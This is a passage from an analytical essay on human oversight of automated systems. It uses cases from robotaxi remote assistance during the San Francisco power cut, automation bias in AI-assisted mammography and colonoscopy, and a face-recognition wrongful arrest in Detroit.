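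In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the car over a radio link, and any lag in the link slows the driver's reactions. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Senator Edward Markey, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car covers four metres in that time. When operators only advise the car, a lag need not cause a crash, because the car keeps driving itself or stays stopped while it waits. Six of the seven companies Markey questioned said their operators do not drive. As a last resort, Tesla lets its operators take over a car that has nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph.

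The engineer Philip Koopman thinks the companies make too much of this distinction. He points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car can be "in charge" of the driving without doing all of it. An operator who tells the car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driver's job. This seems right, and it means that a slow or wrong answer from an operator can have some of the same effects as a slow or wrong decision by a driver.

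### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car could also ask a remote operator to confirm that it was safe to go, and would wait at the junction for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these confirmations as a precaution from the early days of the service and says that they had worked in smaller outages.

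Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, and the cars handled the failures for several hours. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that confirmation requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., around sunset, and that answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions until an operator got to their requests. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

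Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stop in which the car could not continue without outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Both KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, later reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice the number of Waymo cars that had been in the area.

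The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked from 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Cancelling rides does not clear the streets, since each car still has to park or drive back to its depot. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Firefighters also had to move a Waymo out of their way at the substation, but they arrived at 2:20 p.m., so the rush of requests at 5 p.m. cannot explain that case.

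Emergency services phone a Waymo hotline when a robotaxi is in the way. During the power outage, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to it between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. The hotline was supposed to be the backup for cars that remote assistance could not free, but the outage overloaded both. In an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, which came only after the mayor sent a text message.

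### How many cars one person can serve

Robotics researchers had a formula for this kind of problem two decades earlier. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich estimated fan-out (FO), the number of machines one person can serve, from two times. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops too far, and *interaction time* (IT) is how long a person needs to get it going again:

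$$\text{FO} = \frac{\text{NT}}{\text{IT}} + 1$$

While one machine runs on its own for a time NT, an operator who spends a time IT on each request can serve NT/IT others, for a total of NT/IT + 1 machines. If a robotaxi runs for ten minutes between requests and each request takes 20 seconds, one operator can serve 31 cars.

That figure is too high, because it assumes that each car asks at the moment when the operator has finished with the last one, and that the operator grasps every new scene instantly. Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting (WT):

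$$\text{FO} = \frac{\text{NT}}{\text{IT} + \text{WT}} + 1$$

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs time to switch and take in the new situation, or has not noticed that the machine needs help. If queueing adds 10 seconds to each robotaxi request and understanding the situation adds another 20, one operator can serve 13 cars instead of 31. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of one person controlling several drones, including these waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mostly because operators lost situation awareness. The reduction was still 36 percent when the drones were highly automated and needed a person only for exceptions. Robotaxis avoid some of this delay by calling for help themselves, but the operator who answers has not been following the car and must first work out what is happening.

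In an experiment that Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel managed 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, redirecting them to new targets while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance, and their situation awareness suffered. The results suggested that performance starts to fall once a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time. Robotaxi operators may tolerate a heavier load, because answering one car's question is simpler than keeping track of 16 missiles. But a staffing plan that needs them to be busy all the time leaves no spare capacity.

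### A queue for 70 operators

Waymo does not publish how often its cars ask for help, and it describes its average answering time only as "a matter of seconds". The request rates in this table are therefore illustrative, based on an assumed 3,000 cars, 70 operators and 20 seconds per request.

| Requests per car per hour | Total requests per hour | Operators needed | Effect with 70 on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
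| 1 | 3,000 | 17 | 53 are free |
| 4.2 | 12,600 | 70 | None are free |
| 6 | 18,000 | 100 | The backlog starts growing by 5,400 an hour |

If each car requests help once an hour on average, independently of the others, about 17 requests are in progress at a typical moment, with a standard deviation of about 4. Chance alone would in practice never produce enough requests to occupy all 70 operators, because the number would have to rise by 13 standard deviations. A manager with months of ordinary data would see that about three-quarters of the operators were idle, and might reasonably cut staff. But requests are not independent during a power cut, when hundreds of cars need help at the same time, so the average is a poor guide to how many operators are needed.

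The backlog grows by 5,400 requests an hour at first, but it levels off when about 900 cars, or 30 percent of the fleet, are stuck, because a waiting car sends no new requests. The 2,100 cars still moving then send 12,600 requests an hour, as many as 70 people can answer, and each request takes a little over four minutes from start to finish. The backlog gets most of the way to that point within 20 minutes.

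Judging by Waymo's published numbers, the real event was probably more complicated than a surge of quick questions. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If each crossing had needed a 20-second answer, the answers would have taken 39 operator-hours, or about 33 minutes for a pool of 70 operators. So either the requests came in a very short burst, or they took much longer than 20 seconds each, or far fewer than 70 people were available and qualified, but Waymo has not said which.

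Stopped cars probably also made the congestion worse. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could require moving another first. That is hard for a system that handles each car's request separately. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey (2026), the cars settle the vast majority of their requests themselves before an operator replies. This normally keeps the queue short, but at the dark signals where the cars had asked for confirmation, they were more cautious and waited for the reply.

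### Fewer questions or more people

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send. It can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there context it would otherwise have to request from an operator. This is a better fix than hiring more operators, because the cars had been requesting the same fact hundreds of times. In the example above, Waymo would need about 143 operators on duty to answer six requests per car per hour while keeping them busy no more than 70 percent of the time. On an ordinary day, nearly all of them would have nothing to do.

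The company also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. In December, nearly an hour passed between the surge and the decision to suspend the service. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives apologised and said they had improved staffing for major incidents, but they could not say how many staff they had added.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a more general safeguard in its own letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its operators are and, when necessary, brings in more of them or reduces the number of cars available for rides. This does not require predicting what will go wrong. Marking a region as blacked out helps in a blackout, but in an earthquake or a phone network failure the cars would need help with different problems, and could also lose contact with the operators.

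The city made much the same argument to the state commission. It asked for rules requiring each company to write an emergency plan in proportion to its fleet, consult local agencies about it and test it in joint exercises. In reply to the commission's questions, Waymo said that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the proceeding needed to address. The city has the stronger case, because a larger fleet brings more cars to a halt in the same streets when something goes wrong. Stopping is a sensible fallback for one car, but not for several hundred in one district while fire engines are trying to get through. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Cummings also saw the outage as evidence that governments need to regulate remote assistance.

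A 2024 California law, AB 1777, gave companies until July 2026 to provide a hotline on which emergency workers can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. KQED's description of the law mentions no such limit for requests from the cars themselves.

### A wrong answer in Austin

An operator can also answer promptly but incorrectly. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An operator in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes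 these events but does not yet give a probable cause.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office says the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and it does, at least for one kind of advice. A car can reject a proposed path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But the Austin car had stopped, which was the cautious choice, and requested a fact that its software had not determined. It therefore had little basis for rejecting the operator's answer, which led it to start moving again.

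Markey's office also asks whether the operator lacked a US driving licence or was looking at out-of-date video. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the operator was in Michigan and the typical lag to Waymo's American centres is 150 milliseconds, which would hardly matter for a parked bus. The way the work is organised may be more relevant. Operators see each scene only briefly, and Waymo judges them on speed as well as accuracy. If most such questions concern buses with their signals off, the prevalence effect would also make operators more likely to miss signals that are on. Waymo has not published the figures that would show whether most do.

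Human error alone does not explain the school bus incidents either. Austin's school district had reported other Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The Austin car drove past the bus a month after that recall.

### Staffing and secrecy

Markey asked the companies how often their operators step in, and none would tell him. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests means little, since the cars resolve most of them alone and the rate per mile is falling. That is a reason to publish how many requests people answer and how long the cars wait. Without those figures, a city cannot estimate how many cars might stop on its streets in the next emergency. At the March hearing, SFCTA reports, Waymo also declined to give its ratio of operators to cars, although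 it had published both totals two weeks earlier.

Politicians have paid more attention to where the operators sit. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with operators abroad. About half of its remote staff work in two cities in the Philippines, where they hold local driving licences and are trained in American road rules, while a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. Messages take about 250 milliseconds each way from the Philippines, a tenth of a second longer than within the United States. Markey's office considers this an unnecessary risk. One of Waymo's directors told the San Francisco hearing that location had played no part in the December failure. That is plausible, because an extra tenth of a second matters little when cars are waiting for minutes. The companies' letters contain no error rates that would show whether operators trained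 on paper in another country's road rules make more mistakes.

Working conditions vary widely, and the United States has no federal standards for them. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, puts its operators on 12-hour shifts. May Mobility, a smaller shuttle company, gives its operators a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora says that an unanswered request never affects safety because it designed its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, but a vehicle on a crowded city street may have nowhere to pull off.

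### Asking for help compared with being watched

Despite these failures, remote assistance makes more reasonable demands on people than hands-free driving does. Unlike a BlueCruise driver, a robotaxi operator gets a specific question, usually when no collision is imminent, and does not have to watch an uneventful road for hours beforehand. The car handles braking and swerving itself, which it can do faster than a person working over a radio link.

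The safety record so far supports this division of work. Waymo reports that over their first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, and 88 percent fewer in San Francisco. A city that banned the cars because of the power cut would therefore probably have more people hurt on its roads. But the comparison counts crashes, so it does not include harm from a blocked ambulance. It also measures the cars and their operators together, so it does not show how much each contributes.

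A car requests help only when its software registers low confidence. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence, the car sends no request, and nobody is watching who might notice. Constant supervision could, at least in principle, catch such mistakes. The crash figures suggest that they seldom cause serious injury, and those figures are better evidence than any company's assurance. They are less informative about mistakes that happen to do no harm, such as passing a school bus when no child is crossing.

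The operators' work will also change as the software improves. Motional, another of the seven companies, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6 percent now, because its cars have learned to get round them. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, remote operators will increasingly handle only the cases engineers have not solved.

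## Doctors reading scans with AI

Unlike robotaxi operators, who see only the scenes a car flags, radiologists who work with AI usually look at every scan, so they have a chance to correct even its confident mistakes. The evidence on how well doctors do this looks contradictory. In a trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, radiologists working with AI found more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. In a German-led experiment, radiologists made three to four times as many errors when the advice they received was wrong as when it was right. In Poland, doctors who had started using AI in some examinations found fewer precancerous growths in the examinations they did without it.

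### A risk score for every mammogram

European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. The second reader finds roughly one extra cancer for every 2,300 women but doubles the amount of reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned women at four sites in south-west Sweden to one of two procedures. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. The radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to examine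 the image before switching the marks on.

An interim report on the first 80,000 women, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, shows how the cancers found in the AI group were spread across the scores:

| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
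| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The top score picked out 7 percent of the mammograms, and these contained 85 percent of the cancers that the radiologists found.

Lång and colleagues wanted the score to bias the radiologists through the prevalence effect. A radiologist who knows that one mammogram in 14 shows a cancer, rather than one in 164, should be more willing to call the woman back for tests. With d′ = 2, the signal-detection formula for the best threshold lowers it by about 1.3 standard deviations in this case and raises it by about 1.7 for mammograms that score 1 to 7. The higher threshold prevents false alarms, but a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who has good reason to ignore faint signs.

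### More cancers found, with less reading

In the interim analysis, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group than in the standard group (46,345 against 83,231). Lång and colleagues estimate that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same saving for all the women. Radiologists found 29 percent more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group (338 against 262), with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765).

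A good screening programme also leaves few cancers to be diagnosed between screenings. These interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women, 12 percent fewer than the 1.76 in the standard group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers narrowly met their goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20 percent.

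Screening detected 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the standard group. That comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, so the totals were 420 cancers and 355. Two random groups of the same size should have about the same number of cancers. With AI, radiologists found 76 more at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of this difference of 65. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may help. Some might never have caused harm, and treating those does only harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, though the AI group also had 16 cancers of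 the aggressive triple-negative type, compared with 6 in the standard group.

The radiologists were told to call back every woman the AI ranked in the riskiest 1 percent unless the finding was obviously false, yet they called back only 39 percent of them. Hernström and colleagues credit this independence from the AI with keeping false alarms low. But a radiologist who is good at dismissing the AI's false alarms may still overlook the cancers the AI misses.

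The benefit seemed to grow during the trial, from 20 percent more cancers found in the interim analysis to 29 percent more overall. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI and perhaps trusting it more. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones gives 94 cancers found with AI and 59 without it among the last women to join, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the growth. If trust rose, it would have helped whenever the AI was right. Lång and colleagues warned that proof of the AI's safety could lead to over-reliance later.

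### Wrong ratings, planted on purpose

The trial could not show how radiologists respond when the AI is wrong about a particular mammogram. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in this table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release by the Radiological Society of North America.

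| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This study clearly demonstrated automation bias in experts, including radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of practice. It is now mainly of historical interest, because it is weak evidence of how often AI misleads radiologists at work. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the AI was imaginary, that its 30 percent error rate in the test set was far above that of real products, and that no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists were also given a suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly unaided. A rating in the wrong category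 also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

Wrong advice from a colleague might do similar damage. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. In the trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, by contrast, only the AI label had an effect. In the Swedish trial, the second radiologist in the standard group could see the first one's assessment, so the procedure that AI partly replaced also gave radiologists opportunities to defer.

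### Cancers the AI did not mark

A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided, then read the same 60 six weeks later with marks from a real commercial AI. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it marked as suspicious.

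On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. Surprisingly, they did better on its false alarms with the AI than without it, correctly clearing a median of 39 percent of those healthy women, up from 21 percent unaided. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why. The AI had put three marks on a healthy woman's mammogram, with suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 percent. Six of the ten readers wanted to call her back before they saw those scores, and only two did afterwards. A low score may reassure a reader even when it comes with a mark. In both kinds of case, the readers called back fewer women with the AI than without it, as they would if they had raised their threshold for acting on their own suspicions.

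The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, the readers paused to look at points in the image 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. Hall reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) that Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. But a 6 percent drop seems too small to explain on its own why detection fell by almost half. The readers may have looked at some of the cancers and decided they were probably nothing because the AI had not marked them.

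Redirected attention can also help. In another eye-tracking study, led by Jessie Gommers, radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI, RSNA (2025) reported. They spent more time on the areas the AI flagged, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, and less on the rest of the breast, where any cancer the AI missed would be.

Experience may protect doctors better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The readers in Taib's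 study were also very experienced, but they were still misled when the AI failed to mark an abnormality. Both experiments were small, though, and the British readers had little practice with AI and always did the unaided round first.

### How a team can improve while catching fewer errors

These findings are consistent with the Swedish trial, which measured the whole procedure at the AI's real error rate. The many mammograms that the AI scored accurately therefore affected the trial's results much more than the few it scored badly. The experiments measured what readers do when the AI is wrong, which required far more AI errors than usual.

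An example with assumed rates shows how both results can be true. Suppose 1,000 women in a screening programme have cancer, and radiologists working alone would find 70 percent of the cancers. An AI marks 900 of the cancers and misses the other 100. Radiologists using it find 82 percent of the marked cancers but only 40 percent of the unmarked ones.

| | Found among the 900 marked | Found among the 100 unmarked | Total found |
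|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| With AI | 738 | 40 | 778 |

The radiologists find 78 more cancers with the AI, even though they now catch 40 of its 100 misses where they would have caught 70 unaided. If *m* is the share of cancers the AI misses, *g* the gain in detection on marked cancers and *l* the loss on unmarked ones, the overall change in detection is

$$(1-m)\,g - m\,l$$

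and the AI helps as long as

$$m < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

Here *g* is 12 percentage points and *l* is 30, so the AI helps as long as it misses fewer than about 29 percent of cancers. Dratsch's planted suggestions were wrong in 30 percent of cases. If the AI missed that share of cancers, the radiologists would find 694, slightly fewer than they would without it.

The loss *l* probably grows as the AI improves, because its misses become rarer and its users trust it more, but the total number of cancers found can still rise. If the AI missed only 5 percent of cancers and the radiologists caught none of those, they would still find 779. A patient choosing between the two procedures should care about this total, and the Swedish trial is by far the best evidence on it. The trial's count of interval cancers includes those that both the AI and the radiologist missed, so it should have gone up if over-reliance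 had done more harm than the AI did good.

A hospital that treats the radiologist as a check on the AI also needs to know how often radiologists miss the cancers the AI misses. In the example, they miss 60 of those 100 cancers, though their performance alone would suggest 30. This matters most when the AI changes. Suppose an update to the mammography machine raises the AI's misses from 100 to 300. The radiologists would then find 694 cancers instead of 778, and they would have trouble noticing the change because they had come to rely on the AI's marks. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser raises this danger and recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of images from its own population.

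### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

The doctors in these experiments made their errors while using AI, but deskilling would also harm patients whose doctors were not using it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised that share from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

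Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy into routine practice, but where doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

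Nobody assigned the patients or the periods at random, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. Sánchez lists general trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. A heavier workload could also have caused the fall, because doctors with less time per patient inspect the bowel less thoroughly. The mix of patients matters because those aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma being found, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, such as a doctor's reasons for leaving the AI off for a particular patient.

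Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to prompts and searched less actively without them, a habit that could fade quickly if the AI were removed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres.

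| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was stronger because those doctors were still using AI for other patients, and that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. It may also matter that the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, since doctors who never came to depend on it would lose little when it was removed.

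The two studies' results are also closer than their headlines suggest. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma in Poland were 0.69 times what they had been (range 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegians, the figure for polyps was 0.93 (range 0.76 to 1.12). A true figure of about 0.8 would fit both studies and would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28 to about 24 percent. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which make up most of the additional growths found with AI and which a doctor used to prompts might be most likely to overlook.

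A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is more reassuring. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors at one hospital got no worse at unassisted colonoscopy after it introduced AI, and those who had been good at finding adenomas got better. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI. A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per examination without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the AI distracts them with trivial growths. However, the study did not assign patients to AI at random. Doctors may have used it less often for patients they already suspected of having cancer, and even careful matching may not have fully corrected for this.

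The Swedish mammography trial offers a rough check on whether using AI quickly weakens radiologists' unaided reading, as the Polish result might suggest. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. Their unaided reading did not noticeably decline over 20 months of switching back and forth. They found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the standard group, compared with about 5 in the programme before the trial. A decline would have meant fewer cancers found in the standard group, making the AI look better than it was. Regular sessions without AI may have kept the radiologists in practice.

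### Keeping doctors able to catch errors

Readers seem to cope better with an AI's false alarms than with its misses, so Taib and colleagues want developers to set their systems to miss fewer cancers. The obvious way to do this is to mark more, but readers in their study took longer over mammograms with more marks, spending 34 seconds on those with four or more and 25 seconds on those with none. Dratsch suggested displaying the AI's confidence in each output, but a cancer the AI has not marked would have no confidence figure.

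The Swedish rule that radiologists examine the image before switching on the AI's marks takes little effort to follow and makes them search every time. It is a sensible precaution, but the trial tested the whole procedure, so its results can't show how much this rule contributed. Radiologists could also see the risk score from the start, so a low score could still discourage a careful search.

Training alone is unlikely to protect doctors from errors in AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through written cases with advice from a language model. Those given advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those given advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the course helped.

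Hospitals could also measure how well their radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Sánchez proposes tracking how often doctors overrule the AI and auditing how well they perform without it. A more direct test would be to slip known cancers that the AI misses into the normal workload and count how many the radiologists find, much as Wolfe's group did to measure the prevalence effect.

Such tests would be most useful for doctors in training, because the studies of deskilling all followed people who had learned without AI. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. Bainbridge had the same worry about the next generation of plant operators. No study has yet followed doctors who read their first scans with the AI's marks already on them.

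## Police officers checking face-recognition matches

Police use face recognition to identify people in photos or videos. The software turns a face into a set of numbers, compares them with those for every face in a database, such as driving-licence photos or mugshots, and returns a *candidate list* of the most similar faces. An examiner then decides whether any candidate could be the person in the original picture, the *probe image*. Radiologists are experts at reading scans, but most people are poor at comparing strangers' faces, including many who do it for a living.

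In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a false face-recognition match, the first wrongful arrest of this kind to be publicly reported. His lawsuit produced sworn testimony and expert reports that show what each person involved saw and did.

### The search for a watch thief

On 2 October 2018, a security camera filmed a man in a baseball cap stealing five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. King (2023), in *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King*, written for Williams's lawyers, estimates that the still police used had only 17 to 20 pixels between the man's eyes. Makers of face-recognition software had told King that some of their products could work with about 35 pixels if the picture was otherwise close to ideal. In the police still, the cap hid the man's hairline and forehead, the light was poor, and he was not facing the camera.

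Five months later, the Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police. An examiner there chose one and searched about 49 million photos with two different algorithms, each of which returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photo of Williams was ninth on one list, and he was not on the other. His current licence photo was also in the database, but neither algorithm returned it. A search of an FBI database returned no candidates.

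All of this suggested a weak match, but no procedure required the examiner to take it into account. The American Civil Liberties Union, which helped to represent Williams, published her deposition (ACLU, 2023). In it, she said she had known that he was missing from the second list. Asked what she did with that information, she answered, "Nothing." The software showed a similarity score under each photo, but she did not use the scores. Eight of the 13 facial features on her comparison form were at least partly hidden. She judged the other five consistent with Williams, but rated the image as poor.

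A supervisor received only the report with the two photos and approved it within four minutes. The report that went to Detroit stated in capitals that it was not a positive identification and not grounds for an arrest.

This account of what happened next comes mainly from Williams's side of the case, in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). A salesperson had spoken with the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the detective could not get the store's staff to take part in a photo line-up. Instead, he showed six photos to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and she picked Williams. The detective requested an arrest warrant, writing that "Facial recognition came back with a hit". He did not mention that the contractor was not an eyewitness.

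Police arrested Williams outside his home on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Four days after the arrest, the detective decided that Williams was not the man in the video. According to the complaint, Williams was driving home from work, outside Detroit, at the time of the theft.

### Comparing strangers' faces

People correctly match photos of someone they know about 90 percent of the time, but with strangers they can do no better than chance, according to *Expert Report of Dr. Margaret Bull Kovera* (Kovera, 2023), a psychologist's report also written for Williams's lawyers. *Unfamiliar face recognition* reports that even with high-quality, front-facing photos and no time limit, people typically have error rates of 15 to 20 percent on a standard test. Professionals are not necessarily better. In *Passport officers' errors in face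 matching* (White, Kemp and Jenkins, 2014), passport officers compared photo cards with the people presenting them and accepted 14 percent of the cards that showed someone else.

Police examiners have a harder task, because software has chosen the faces for their similarity. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) reproduced this task with real Australian passport photos. Participants saw an applicant's photo above those of eight candidates, whom commercial software had selected from more than a million passport holders. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked candidate with a photo of the applicant taken, on average, six to ten years earlier. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say the applicant was absent.

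| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff had been in the job for eight years on average and used this software to check about 60 lists a day, but they did no better than people with no training. Answering "absent" every time would have scored 50 percent, better than either group, but would have caught no fraud. The time limit does not seem to explain the result, because 36 students in an earlier round had no limit and got only 45 percent right on adult faces and 39 percent on children's.

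Among the passport staff, accuracy ranged from 20 to 85 percent and was unrelated to years of service. Practice may not help much if nobody tells the staff when they are wrong. White and colleagues cite other research in which feedback improved face matching.

### More photos, more lookalikes

In an older test that White and colleagues describe, people made errors in 30 percent of cases when looking for a face among ten that researchers had put together. People using the passport lists made errors in more than half. Part of the difference comes from ageing, since the older test used photos taken minutes apart. But people also did worse on passport lists that did not contain the applicant, where ageing cannot matter. White and colleagues conclude that software searching a huge database finds people who are easier to mistake for the applicant.

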